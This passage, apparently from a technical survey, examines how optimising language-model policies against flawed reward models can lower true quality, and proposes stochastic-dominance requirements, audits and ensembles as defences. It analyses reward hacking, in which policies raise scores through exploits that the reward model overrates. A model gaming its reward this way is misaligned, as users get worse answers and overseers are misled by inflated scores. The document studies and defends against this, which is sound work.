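At any single prompt, best-of-N sampling and the exact optimum under a KL penalty preserve stability, because both change a response's probability by a factor that depends only on its score, which leaves the mix of responses at each score unchanged. They can still do harm if monotonicity fails. Stability can fail when scores are pooled across prompts, because the mix of prompts behind each score changes. It can also fail for a trained network, which only approximates the exact optimum and so can favor one of two equally scored responses.

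### The surrogate paradox in medicine

Doctors face the same problem when they judge a treatment by a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) gives two examples. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the diabetes drug Jardiance because it lowered blood glucose, and later results showed that it also reduced cardiovascular deaths. The agency approved aducanumab because it reduced plaque in the brains of Alzheimer's patients, but later results showed no effect on how the patients fared.

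The surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves a surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment harms patients. In the best-known case, the surrogate was extra heartbeats after a heart attack, which are a risk factor for sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial took patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed and randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the death counts over an average of 10 months as 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide and 22 of 725 on placebo. The researchers stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final death counts as 63 of 755 and 26 of 743.

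If fewer extra beats are a good sign both with and without the drugs, these results mean stability failed. Patients on the drugs must have had a higher risk of death than patients with the same number of extra beats who were not on them.

The paradox can also arise when a treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. Suppose each extra unit of the surrogate improves the outcome by one point for 60% of people and worsens it by one point for the other 40%, so raising the surrogate helps on average. If a treatment lowers the surrogate by one unit in the first group and raises it by three in the second, the average surrogate rises by 0.6 units but the average outcome falls by 1.8 points. The same could happen if a chatbot became more detailed only where users want short answers.

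*On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes surrogate paradoxes in the average, in the distribution and in individual cases. In its example, the treatment never worsens anyone's surrogate, and a better surrogate never harms anyone. The chance of a good outcome is 50% at the low level of the surrogate and 75% at the high level, with or without treatment, so stability and monotonicity both hold. The treatment raises the overall chance of a good outcome by three percentage points, yet 23.5% of people do worse with it. Under these two conditions, dominance in the measured reward implies dominance in the true reward, but the conditions protect individuals no better than dominance itself does.

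Researchers have proposed many conditions that rule out the paradox. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists several, including some that researchers can test with data. Hsiao and colleagues point out that researchers can test such conditions only in a study that measured the true outcome, but need them to hold in a later study that measured only the surrogate.

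Their own method estimates how much the later study would have to differ from the earlier one for the treatment to do harm. They generate many variations on the earlier study's relationship between surrogate and outcome, and calculate the treatment's effect under each. If even small variations make the effect negative, the surrogate gives little reassurance that the treatment is safe.

Hsiao and colleagues also describe the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement in a surrogate that, based on past trials, predicts a real benefit. A rule based on this threshold treats larger improvements as safer, but the largest improvements can be the most suspicious when a policy optimises a flawed score.

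### Best-of-N with one exploit

Suppose a reference policy answers a prompt with an adequate response 50% of the time, a good response 49% of the time and an exploit 1% of the time. Adequate responses have a score and a true reward of 1, and good responses have a score and a true reward of 2. Exploits have a score of 3 but a true reward of 0. The table shows the results of best-of-N sampling.

| N | Adequate | Good | Exploit | Mean score | Mean true reward |
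|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 1.51 | 1.48 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 92.0% | 4.9% | 2.02 | 1.87 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 90.3% | 9.6% | 2.09 | 1.81 |
| 30 | 0.0% | 74.0% | 26.0% | 2.26 | 1.48 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 36.6% | 63.4% | 2.63 | 0.73 |

Best-of-N always dominates the reference on the score it selects by, and each row here dominates the rows above it on that score. The mean true reward peaks at N = 5, returns to its starting level at about N = 30, and is half that level at N = 100. The extra samples mostly replace adequate responses with good ones until few adequate responses remain, and then mostly replace good responses with exploits.

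Best-of-N does not dominate the reference in true reward for any N above 1. The mean is highest at N = 5, but the chance of a worthless response there is 4.9%, up from 1% at N = 1. A designer who adopted dominance to protect the low end of the distribution would already lose that protection at N = 2.

Statistical certification makes the problem worse because it will almost certainly reject the best policy in the table and certify the worst. With 1,000 responses from each policy, the earlier acceptance rule requires a gap of 8.6 percentage points at every threshold. The best policy, N = 5, almost certainly fails because 95.1% of its responses score 2 or less, compared with 99% for the reference, a gap of only 3.9 points. The worst policy, N = 100, passes with gaps of 50 and 62 points.

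Checking the reward model on the reference policy's responses would probably not reveal the problem. Its average error on them is only 0.03 points, because it misjudges 1% of them. If people rated 50 random responses, there would be a 61% chance that they saw no exploits.

In this example, stability holds because each score always has the same true reward, but monotonicity fails at the top score. If the reward model instead used coarser scores and labelled both good responses and exploits "high", the average true reward of "high" responses would be 1.96 under the reference and 0.73 at N = 100, so stability would fail. Monotonicity would appear to hold, because true reward would rise from "low" to "high" in the reference's data.

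Hsiao and colleagues' question is useful when the designer doesn't know what responses with a score of 3 are worth. At N = 100, the policy has a higher mean true reward than the reference only if those responses are worth at least 1.2. At N = 10, they need to be worth only about −3.8 or more. The smaller N is therefore much safer for a designer who has seen few such responses, though only with respect to the mean.

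Softer selection also limits the damage. In the version that Aminian and colleagues study, with weights of e, e² and e³ for the three types, the share of exploits levels off at about 3.9% as N grows, and the mean true reward at 1.66. This is below the peak of 1.87, but drawing too many samples no longer ruins the policy. Aminian and colleagues conclude from theory and experiments that softening helps most when the reward model is poor. The reason is that their measure of the reward model's error depends on how soft the selection is. Under very soft selection it is the ordinary mean squared error on the reference's responses, and as selection hardens it approaches the largest squared error on any response.

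### Best-of-N on school mathematics

In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. They drew 512 responses to each problem from three small language models and scored them with two reward models, OASST-RM-2.1 and Skywork-Reward-V2. The true reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

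With the OASST model, the average score of the selected response rose with N for all three language models, while accuracy peaked and then fell. For Qwen, the peak was at N = 1, so selecting by score never improved accuracy. The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy from using N = 256 instead of a single response.

| Language model | Selected by OASST | Selected by Skywork |
|---|---|---|
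| Gemma-2-2B | +4.23 | +23.71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.51 | +15.92 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −1.50 | +3.11 |

When outcomes are either right or wrong, the reference dominates any policy with lower accuracy. With the OASST model, best-of-256 dominated Llama and Qwen in score, but they dominated it in true reward. The scores alone would have shown an improvement in all six cases. The two losses are small, but a user would have generated 256 responses per problem and gotten less accurate answers than a single response gives.

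Schweisthal and colleagues propose choosing N with true outcomes. They assume that the designer has records of one response per prompt, each with its true reward, and can draw further responses and score them. A recorded response counts more if best-of-N would be more likely to select it. Its weight is

w = (Fᴺ − F₋ᴺ) / (F − F₋),

where F is the share of the reference's responses to that prompt with the same score or a lower one, and F₋ is the share with a strictly lower score. In the three-response example at N = 10, an adequate response has a weight of 0.002, a good one 1.84 and an exploit 9.56. The calculation needs only samples and scores, so it works for commercial models whose developers don't reveal response probabilities.

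The weights make the estimates noisy. At N = 256, the 3,973 records in the experiment were only as informative as about 25 equally weighted ones. Schweisthal and colleagues therefore also predict the true reward from the score. They average the predictions for the responses that best-of-N would select, then use the weighted records to correct the predictions' errors. The corrected estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor.

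Their cautious rule departs from the reference, N = 1, only when true outcomes support the change. For each candidate N, it computes a lower confidence bound on the improvement over N = 1, adjusted for having tried several candidates. It picks the N with the highest bound if that bound is above zero, and otherwise keeps N = 1. As the number of records grows, the chance of choosing a policy with a lower average reward than the reference falls to at most the permitted error rate, which was 5% in the experiments.

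The next table shows how the rules did with the OASST scores. Each percentage is the share of 100 repetitions in which the chosen N lowered accuracy on separate test problems. Each repetition used a new set of recorded responses.

| How the rule chooses N | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 256 | +4.23 (0%) | −0.51 (100%) | −1.50 (100%) |
| Highest corrected estimate | +4.51 (0%) | −0.09 (53%) | −0.82 (73%) |
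| Cautious rule, corrected estimate | +3.98 (0%) | −0.05 (12%) | −0.19 (14%) |
| Cautious rule, weighted records only | +3.25 (0%) | +0.01 (0%) | 0.00 (1%) |

Caution prevented most harmful choices, but the rule with the corrected estimate still made them more than twice as often as the permitted 5%. The guarantee holds only as the number of records grows without bound, and at N = 256 the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% of the time for Llama and 85% for Qwen. When Schweisthal and colleagues also allowed N = 512, the shares of harmful choices rose to 24% and 33%. Using only the weighted records avoided nearly all harmful choices but gave up much of the possible improvement when the reward model was good. With Skywork scores, this version gained 0.38 of an available 3.11 points for Qwen, compared with 2.23 for the corrected estimate.

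The rule protects only the average true reward, which is enough for dominance on GSM8K because the reward there has only two levels. For rewards with more levels, a designer could treat "at or below t" as a separate yes-or-no outcome for each threshold t, and require a bound that holds at all thresholds simultaneously. That would take more records, and the tails would again be the hardest part.

Other recent work finds that optimising a flawed score eventually lowers the true reward. Aminian and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Huang and others that ordinary best-of-N over-optimises when N is large and the reward model's error stays fixed. Training on a flawed score, rather than selecting with it, also eventually lowered the gold reward under some settings in both Wolf and colleagues' iterated experiments and Zhang and colleagues' experiments with heavy-tailed scores.

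### Who judges the result

Chittepu and colleagues used the same cost model to train RAD and to count how many of its responses were safe. This kind of evaluation can show whether training also lowered costs on new prompts, but not whether the costs are right. In the three-response example, best-of-100 would still average 2.63 under the reward model on any number of similar prompts.

An independent judge helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Suppose a second judge recognises one exploit in five and gives it 0, but otherwise agrees with the first. Best-of-100 then averages 2.25 and the reference 1.50, so the average still wrongly favours best-of-100. The judge would have to recognise about 60% of the exploits to reverse that. But 12.7% of best-of-100's responses now score 0, compared with 0.2% of the reference's, so best-of-100 clearly fails to dominate under the second judge.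 A dominance check can therefore reveal an exploit that a comparison of averages misses, provided the scores come from a judge that the policy wasn't trained against.

However, judges built from similar language models may share the same weaknesses. RAD's second evaluation, in which GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of responses, is more informative than the cost model's own scores, but it still relies on one model to assess another's output. A judge also stops being independent if engineers repeatedly use it to pick the best of many training runs, because that is another form of best-of-N selection.

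Landesberg and Narayan propose auditing each new policy against a small sample of true outcomes. They first learn a function f that predicts the true outcome from the judge's score and other features, such as length, using labelled responses from the reference policy. They then label a few responses from the new policy and test whether

E[T − f] = 0,

where T is the true outcome. If the average error differs from zero, the designer has to relearn f for that policy or give up estimating its true reward.

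In the three-response example, a function that cannot decrease as the score rises would assign both good responses and exploits a value of 1.96, their average under the reference policy. For best-of-100, it predicts a mean of 1.96, but the true mean is 0.73, a difference large enough to detect with a couple of dozen labels. For best-of-10, the error is only 0.15, and the designer would need about 58 labels for a 50% chance of detecting it.

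The experiment used five policies and 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The function learned from the base policy passed the audit for a near-copy of that policy, a stronger model and a version with a different system prompt. It failed for a deliberately unhelpful policy, whose outcomes were 0.31 lower than predicted. Confidence intervals built on the judge's raw scores missed the true value in all 50 repetitions, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. With labels for only 5% of the responses, the method ranked 99% of policy pairs correctly at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything.

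The "true outcomes" in this experiment came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows that a cheap judge can stand in for an expensive one but doesn't show that either agrees with people. The audit also tests only the average error. Overrated responses can offset underrated ones, so a policy could pass even if its worst responses got worse. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the errors separately in each tenth of the score range when the designer needs more than an average.

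The most direct way to audit dominance is to collect true outcomes, rather than scores, from both policies and compare their distributions. This needs as many samples as any other certificate, so a few hundred human labels can test the middle of the distribution but not rare disasters. Designers can get more from those labels by choosing which responses to check. In the three-response example, about 20 of every 2,000 reference responses are exploits, and they all have the top score. Labelling the 20 highest-scoring of 2,000 responses would almost certainly find the exploit, while 50 random labels would probably miss it. This works when optimisation will push the policy towards responses that the reference already gives occasionally. A trained policy can also learn exploits that the reference never produced, so the designer has to repeat the check on the new policy's highest-scoring responses.

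## Requiring dominance under many reward functions

A designer who doesn't know which reward is right can require dominance under every reward in a plausible set:

P(r(learned) ≤ t) ≤ P(r(reference) ≤ t) for every threshold t and every reward r in the set.

The set of reward functions might contain several reward models, every reward that fits the recorded comparisons, or one reward for each user. If any reward in the set ranks responses in the same order as the true reward, the learned policy also dominates the reference policy in true reward. The designer doesn't need to know which one, and this result doesn't require the stability condition that was necessary with a single score.

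In the earlier example with one exploit, the reference policy gave an adequate response 50% of the time, a good one 49% of the time and an exploit 1% of the time. Suppose a lenient reward model scores these 1, 2 and 3, and a strict one scores them 1, 2 and 0. Requiring dominance under the strict model rules out any policy that gives exploits more than 1% of the time, so best-of-N sampling on the lenient model's scores now fails the requirement for every N above 1. A learned policy can still replace adequate responses with good ones, which raises the mean true reward from 1.48 to as much as 1.98.

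But the learned policy can't remove the exploits, because the lenient model rates them as the best responses and a policy that gives fewer of them scores 3 less often. A policy that always gives a good response therefore fails the requirement, although no available policy has a higher true reward. It would pass if the designer required only second-order dominance, because under either model, nobody who dislikes risk would trade a certain score of 2 for the reference policy's mixture.

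### Beating an expert whose reward is unknown

The idea of guarding against a whole class of rewards comes from apprenticeship learning, in which a system learns a task by watching an expert. Abbeel and Ng (2004) assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed and whether it stays on the road. Their system learns to match the expert's average total of each feature, so it earns about the same average return as the expert under any weights. This also means that it performs poorly if the expert does.

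In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, recast the problem as a game. One player picks the weights w, which are non-negative and add up to 1, to make the apprentice look as bad as possible next to the expert. The other player picks the apprentice's policy π. The value of the game is

v* = max over π of min over w of w · (μ(π) − μ_E),

where μ(π) lists the apprentice's average discounted total of each feature and μ_E lists the expert's. This value is never negative. For any fixed weights, the best policy does at least as well as the expert, and by von Neumann's minimax theorem the value is the same whichever player moves first, as long as the apprentice may choose among policies at random.

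The algorithm starts with equal weights and finds the best policy for them. It then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy did worst compared with the expert, and finds the best policy for the new weights. After many rounds, the apprentice picks one of these policies at random at the start of each run. With high probability, the apprentice's expected return is at least the expert's plus v*, minus a small error.

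The number of demonstrations needed grows only logarithmically with the number of features. To keep the error below 5% of the range of possible returns with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 8,600 demonstrations with three features and about 19,000 with a thousand, if the algorithm's other approximations are exact.

Syed and Schapire tested the method in a driving simulator with a fast expert who ignored collisions and a bad expert who drove slowly and tried to hit things.

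| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Apprentice that matches the fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Apprentice trained with the game | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Apprentice that matches the bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Apprentice trained with the game | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The game improves on the expert because the features already encode that speed is good and that collisions and leaving the road are bad. With no expert, the method produced a driver that went as fast as it could without risking either.

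The guarantee covers only average returns. Suppose an expert always scores 0.9 on each of two features. An apprentice flips a coin to choose between two policies, one that scores 2 on the first feature and 0 on the second, and another that scores 0 and 2. It averages 1 on each feature, so it has a higher average return than the expert under every set of weights. But it scores 0 on each feature half the time, which the expert never does, so it doesn't dominate the expert when either feature alone is the reward.

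*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) takes a similar approach to question answering, assuming only that the true reward belongs to a given class. The paper shows that a learner can match the demonstrator's reward without learning to copy the demonstrator. In the extreme case where every answer to every question is correct, any policy earns the full reward, even one that does not predict the demonstrator's answers.

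### From average returns to whole distributions

*Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance* (Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues, 2025) requires the imitator's distribution of rewards, not just its average, to dominate the demonstrations' distribution across a range of reward functions. The aim is an imitator that supports different kinds of demonstrations instead of blending them.

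For example, suppose half the demonstrations are fast and rough, scoring 2 for speed and 0 for comfort, and the other half are slow and smooth, scoring 0 and 2. An imitator that always drives at a moderate pace scores 1 on both. It matches the demonstrators' average however speed and comfort are weighted, but it never scores 2 for speed, as half the demonstrations do, so it fails the dominance requirement. If no way of driving is both fast and smooth, the imitator can meet the requirement only by driving each way half the time.

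Training uses optimal transport to match the imitator's runs with demonstrations. The objective is defined on the matched pairs, so it depends on the matching. If we match fast runs with smooth demonstrations, every pair has a loss of 2 on one feature, even when the imitator has copied both styles perfectly. There is no loss if we match each run with a demonstration of the same style. If every run in a single pairing is at least as good as its demonstration on every feature, the imitator dominates the demonstrations under every non-negative weighting of the features.

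Dominating the demonstrations in this way is easier than beating each of them on every feature. Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues try to get as close as possible to that harder goal in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*.

Inverse reinforcement learning uses dominance to infer an expert's reward. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2025) treats the reward for an action as random and learns its distribution. The method adjusts that distribution to reduce the total amount by which the learner's return quantiles exceed the expert's, so it searches for rewards under which the expert dominates the learner. Matching averages alone would not show how much the rewards vary. But the method does not guarantee that the learner dominates the expert, which is what a designer with a reference policy needs.

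### Rankings instead of rewards

*Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes SDPO, a method that needs no reward function. It starts from a policy and several users' rankings of its outputs. Standard training on human feedback treats differences between rankings as noise around one shared reward, so a majority can override everyone else. SDPO treats these differences as real disagreements and is designed to improve the policy for every user.

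A policy dominates the initial one for a given user if its expected reward is at least as high under every reward function that agrees with the user's ranking. This is first-order stochastic dominance with outputs ordered by rank. Applying a non-decreasing utility to a reward function that agrees with the ranking gives another that also agrees with it, so here a condition on expected rewards constrains the whole distribution.

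Moving probability from one output to another preserves dominance for every user if they all rank the second output at least as high as the first. Suppose a policy picks each of four routes, A, B, C and D, 25% of the time. One user ranks them A, B, C, D and the other ranks them B, A, D, C. Both users prefer A and B to C and D, so the policy can move all the probability from C and D to A and B. But it can't move any of B's original 25% to A, because the second user prefers B. Always choosing A would therefore violate dominance for the second user.

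To set a training target, SDPO goes through the users in random order. It gives each user's top-ranked output the probability of outputs that everyone ranks below it. In the example, the user who goes first gets a 75% chance of their favorite route and the other keeps 25%, so random ordering gives each route 50% on average. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy towards this target. The rule guarantees that the target dominates the reference policy, but the trained network only approximates the target.

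Farajzadeh and colleagues tested SDPO on Point Bot, a simulated robot that moves across a plane to a goal. Two simulated rankers both preferred shorter paths, but only one ranked paths lower for crossing gray regions. The initial policy imitated demonstrations that reflected both preferences. One competing method trained a policy on a weighted combination of the rankers' true rewards, with a bonus for varied paths. The other, self-play preference optimization, trains a policy to win comparisons between its own outputs.

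| Measure | Combined true reward | Self-play | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in ranker 1's reward | +0.843 | +1.800 | +0.620 |
| Change in ranker 2's reward | −0.404 | −0.223 | +0.438 |
| Change in an equal mixture of both rewards | +0.549 | +1.772 | +1.090 |
| Dominance for ranker 1 | 79.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Dominance for ranker 2 | 36.4% | 41.0% | 98.8% |
| Win rate for ranker 1 | 78.7% | 96.6% | 69.2% |
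| Win rate for ranker 2 | 36.2% | 40.8% | 72.1% |

The reward changes are in standard deviations of the initial policy's reward. To measure dominance, Farajzadeh and colleagues drew 100 paths from each policy and counted how many new paths they could pair, one to one, with initial paths that the ranker placed lower. A figure of 41% means that, for some level of quality, the share of paths at or below that level is about 59 percentage points higher under the new policy than under the initial one.

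Only SDPO improved the policy for both rankers. But self-play raised the equal mixture of their rewards by much more, so a designer who cares about the total would choose self-play. The method trained on the true rewards is a weak baseline. It did worst on that mixture despite having the most information, which suggests that its training stopped well short of the best policy or that the bonus for variety substantially reduced its reward.

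The test is also small, with one simulated task and two rankers who agree about path length. The published results don't show how much the figures vary between training runs, and 100 paths per policy are too few to learn much about rare bad paths.

Comparing policies separately for each user rules out a policy that helps most users by repeatedly failing the same person, though anyone can still get a worse path on a particular run.

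### Conflicting rewards and missing data

Adding a reward to the set can only reduce the number of acceptable policies. In the extreme case, one reward is the negative of another. Dominance under the first requires F(t) ≤ G(t) at every threshold, and dominance under its negative requires the opposite, so the learned policy must have the same outcome distribution as the reference policy. Syed and Schapire found the same thing for averages. They advise a designer who doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad to include both the feature and its negative. If the designer does this for every feature, the value of their game is zero and the apprentice mimics the expert.

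Large groups of users can have almost the same effect even if no two of them have exactly opposite preferences. If ten users rank outputs independently at random, the chance that they all agree about a given pair is 1 in 512. Noise is a problem even when everyone wants the same thing. If each user independently misjudges a given pair 10% of the time, all ten rank it correctly only 35% of the time, and 50 users all do so only 0.5% of the time. A method that treats every disagreement as real would reject most improvements because of these mistakes.

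Missing comparisons also prevent the policy from changing. The most cautious set of rewards contains every reward that fits the data, which *Offline Inverse RL* calls the feasible reward set when the data are an expert's demonstrations. Suppose annotators preferred one response to another, and nobody compared either with a third. Some rewards that fit this comparison rank the third response at the top and others rank it at the bottom, so the learned policy must give it the same probability as the reference policy does. The same is true of almost every response a language model could give. The set also includes every choice of constants for the prompts, so dominance under every reward in it requires conditional dominance even if the designer pools the scores.

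A useful requirement therefore needs assumptions that narrow the set of reward functions, such as a short list of features, each known to raise or lower the reward. If these assumptions exclude the true reward function, a policy can dominate the reference policy under every remaining one and still make people worse off.

When users want opposite things, a designer can let each user choose from a set of policies instead of looking for one that suits everyone. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) discusses methods that compute such a set, using strict first-order dominance to decide which policies belong in it. Letting users choose is practical for a personal assistant but not for a decision that affects everyone at once, such as the timing of traffic lights.

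Certifying dominance under many rewards is easier than finding a policy that achieves it. The acceptance rule for a single reward wrongly passes a policy at most 5% of the time, and it needs no correction for the number of rewards if the policy must pass under all of them. A policy that fails to dominate under one of the rewards can be accepted only if it wrongly passes under that reward, which happens at most 5% of the time. However, each added reward gives the rule another chance to reject a policy that does dominate under all of them.

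### Reward models that make the same mistakes

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained separately, usually on similar data. Engineers typically average the models' scores, whereas a dominance requirement must hold under every model. Suppose all five models in an ensemble score a good response 2, but four score an exploit 3 and the fifth scores it 0. The exploit's average score is 2.4, so a policy trained on the average learns to give it. Requiring dominance under all five models prevents the policy from giving the exploit more often than the reference policy does.

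Neither approach helps if all five models overrate the exploit. *Helping or Herding?* found that ensembles reduce but don't eliminate reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors. Some exploits survived because every model in the ensemble made similar errors. Ensembles did better than single models, and ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

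Two papers from 2026 reach similar conclusions. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that gains in a reward model's score carry over to the true reward when the two rewards are close on the original model's responses, and uses this to explain why averaging several reward models helps. But *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* trained a language model on the judgements of several evaluators and found that its accuracy on GSM8K's mathematics problems rose at first, then fell with longer training while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The same happened with a single evaluator, although the ensemble's reward curve was smoother.

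Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain the limits of averaging by splitting each model's error into a part shared by all the models and a part of its own. Averaging reduces only the second part. If J models have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, the ensemble is worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

models with independent errors. Five models with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.67, and no number of models with that correlation is worth more than 2.

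They also bound how much the average score of the response selected in best-of-K sampling can overstate its quality. Ignoring constants that depend only on the prompt, the expected overstatement is at most √(2v log K), where v is the variance of the averaged error if the errors are normally distributed. With K = 100 and a standard deviation of 1 for each model's error, the bound is 3.0 points for one model and 1.4 for five with independent errors. If the five models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the bound is 2.4, and adding more such models can't bring it below 2.1.

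Agreement between the models is therefore weak evidence that they are right. If five models all give a padded answer a score of 2, the answer may be worth 2, or it may be worth 0.5 and all five may overrate it by 1.5. Afrin and Shihab prove that telling these cases apart requires an outside measure of quality or further assumptions.

How well a veto works depends on how often all the models miss the same exploit, and correlations between pairs of models don't determine this. Suppose each of three models misses half of all exploits, and the errors of any two are independent. The share that all three miss could then be anything from zero to a quarter. Afrin and Shihab cite recent work by Chen that makes the same point about groups of models that vote on answers.

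An outside measure can also mislead engineers. If they use one stronger judge to stand in for true quality, that judge's random errors look exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two measures with independent errors, ideally two different kinds of measure, such as an exact answer checker and a separate judge. Engineers can then calculate the errors separately with each measure and take the covariance between the two sets, which removes the measures' own noise.

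Ensembles also cost more to train or run, as *UMM-RM* (2025) points out. Some designs save money by sharing most of one network among the members, but this probably makes the members more likely to make the same errors.

### Dominance under each reward doesn't cover their sum

A policy can dominate the reference policy under each of two rewards but not under their sum. Suppose the reference policy's responses score (0, 1) or (1, 0) on the two rewards, and a new policy's responses score (0, 0) or (1, 1), with equal probability in both cases. Each reward is 0 half the time and 1 half the time under both policies, so the new policy dominates the reference under each reward. But the sum of the rewards is always 1 under the reference policy, and it is 0 half the time under the new policy. If the rewards are helpfulness and safety, every response from the reference policy is either helpful or safe,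 while half of the new policy's responses are neither.

The average of the sum can't fall, because it equals the sum of the averages. The rest of the sum's distribution depends on which scores occur together, which comparing each score separately doesn't capture. Adding the sum to the set of rewards would catch the problem in this example, but a designer may not know how to weigh helpfulness against safety. Requiring dominance under every non-negative weighting is stricter but still does not cover every case.

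Suppose a reference policy scores (0, 0) or (1, 1) on two rewards and a new policy scores (2, 0) or (0, 2), with equal chances in each case. With weights w and 1 − w, the reference scores 0 or 1, while the new policy scores 2w or 2 − 2w. The larger of the new policy's scores is at least 1 and the smaller is at least 0, so the new policy dominates under every weighting. But someone who needs at least 1 on both rewards gets it half the time from the reference and never from the new policy.

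Some of these cases also satisfy Kaya and colleagues' condition, which compares how often all the rewards are low together. The table applies each requirement to three pairs of policies.

| What the designer requires | (0, 1) or (1, 0) becomes (0, 0) or (1, 1) | (0, 0) or (1, 1) becomes (0, 1) or (1, 0) | (0, 0) or (1, 1) becomes (2, 0) or (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance under each reward separately | Passes | Passes | Passes |
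| Kaya and colleagues' condition | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Dominance under every weighted sum | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| A pairing that is at least as good on every reward | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The last row is the condition in Strassen's theorem. It guarantees dominance for every score that never falls when one of the rewards rises, such as their sum or the lower of the two. With equal-sized samples, engineers can check it by trying to match each new response with a different reference response that is no better on any reward. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (2024) turns this matching into a statistical test that tolerates small violations.

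SDPO's rule for moving probability meets this stronger condition because it only moves probability to outputs that all users rank at least as high. The rule would never turn (1, 0) into (0, 0). SDPO's target therefore also dominates under any measure of group welfare that never falls when a user gets an output they rank higher. The Point Bot results don't confirm this for the trained policy, because Farajzadeh and colleagues paired the paths separately for each ranker. Scores of 100% and 98.8% are possible even if no single pairing satisfies both rankers. Counting the pairs that both rankers accept would have tested this.
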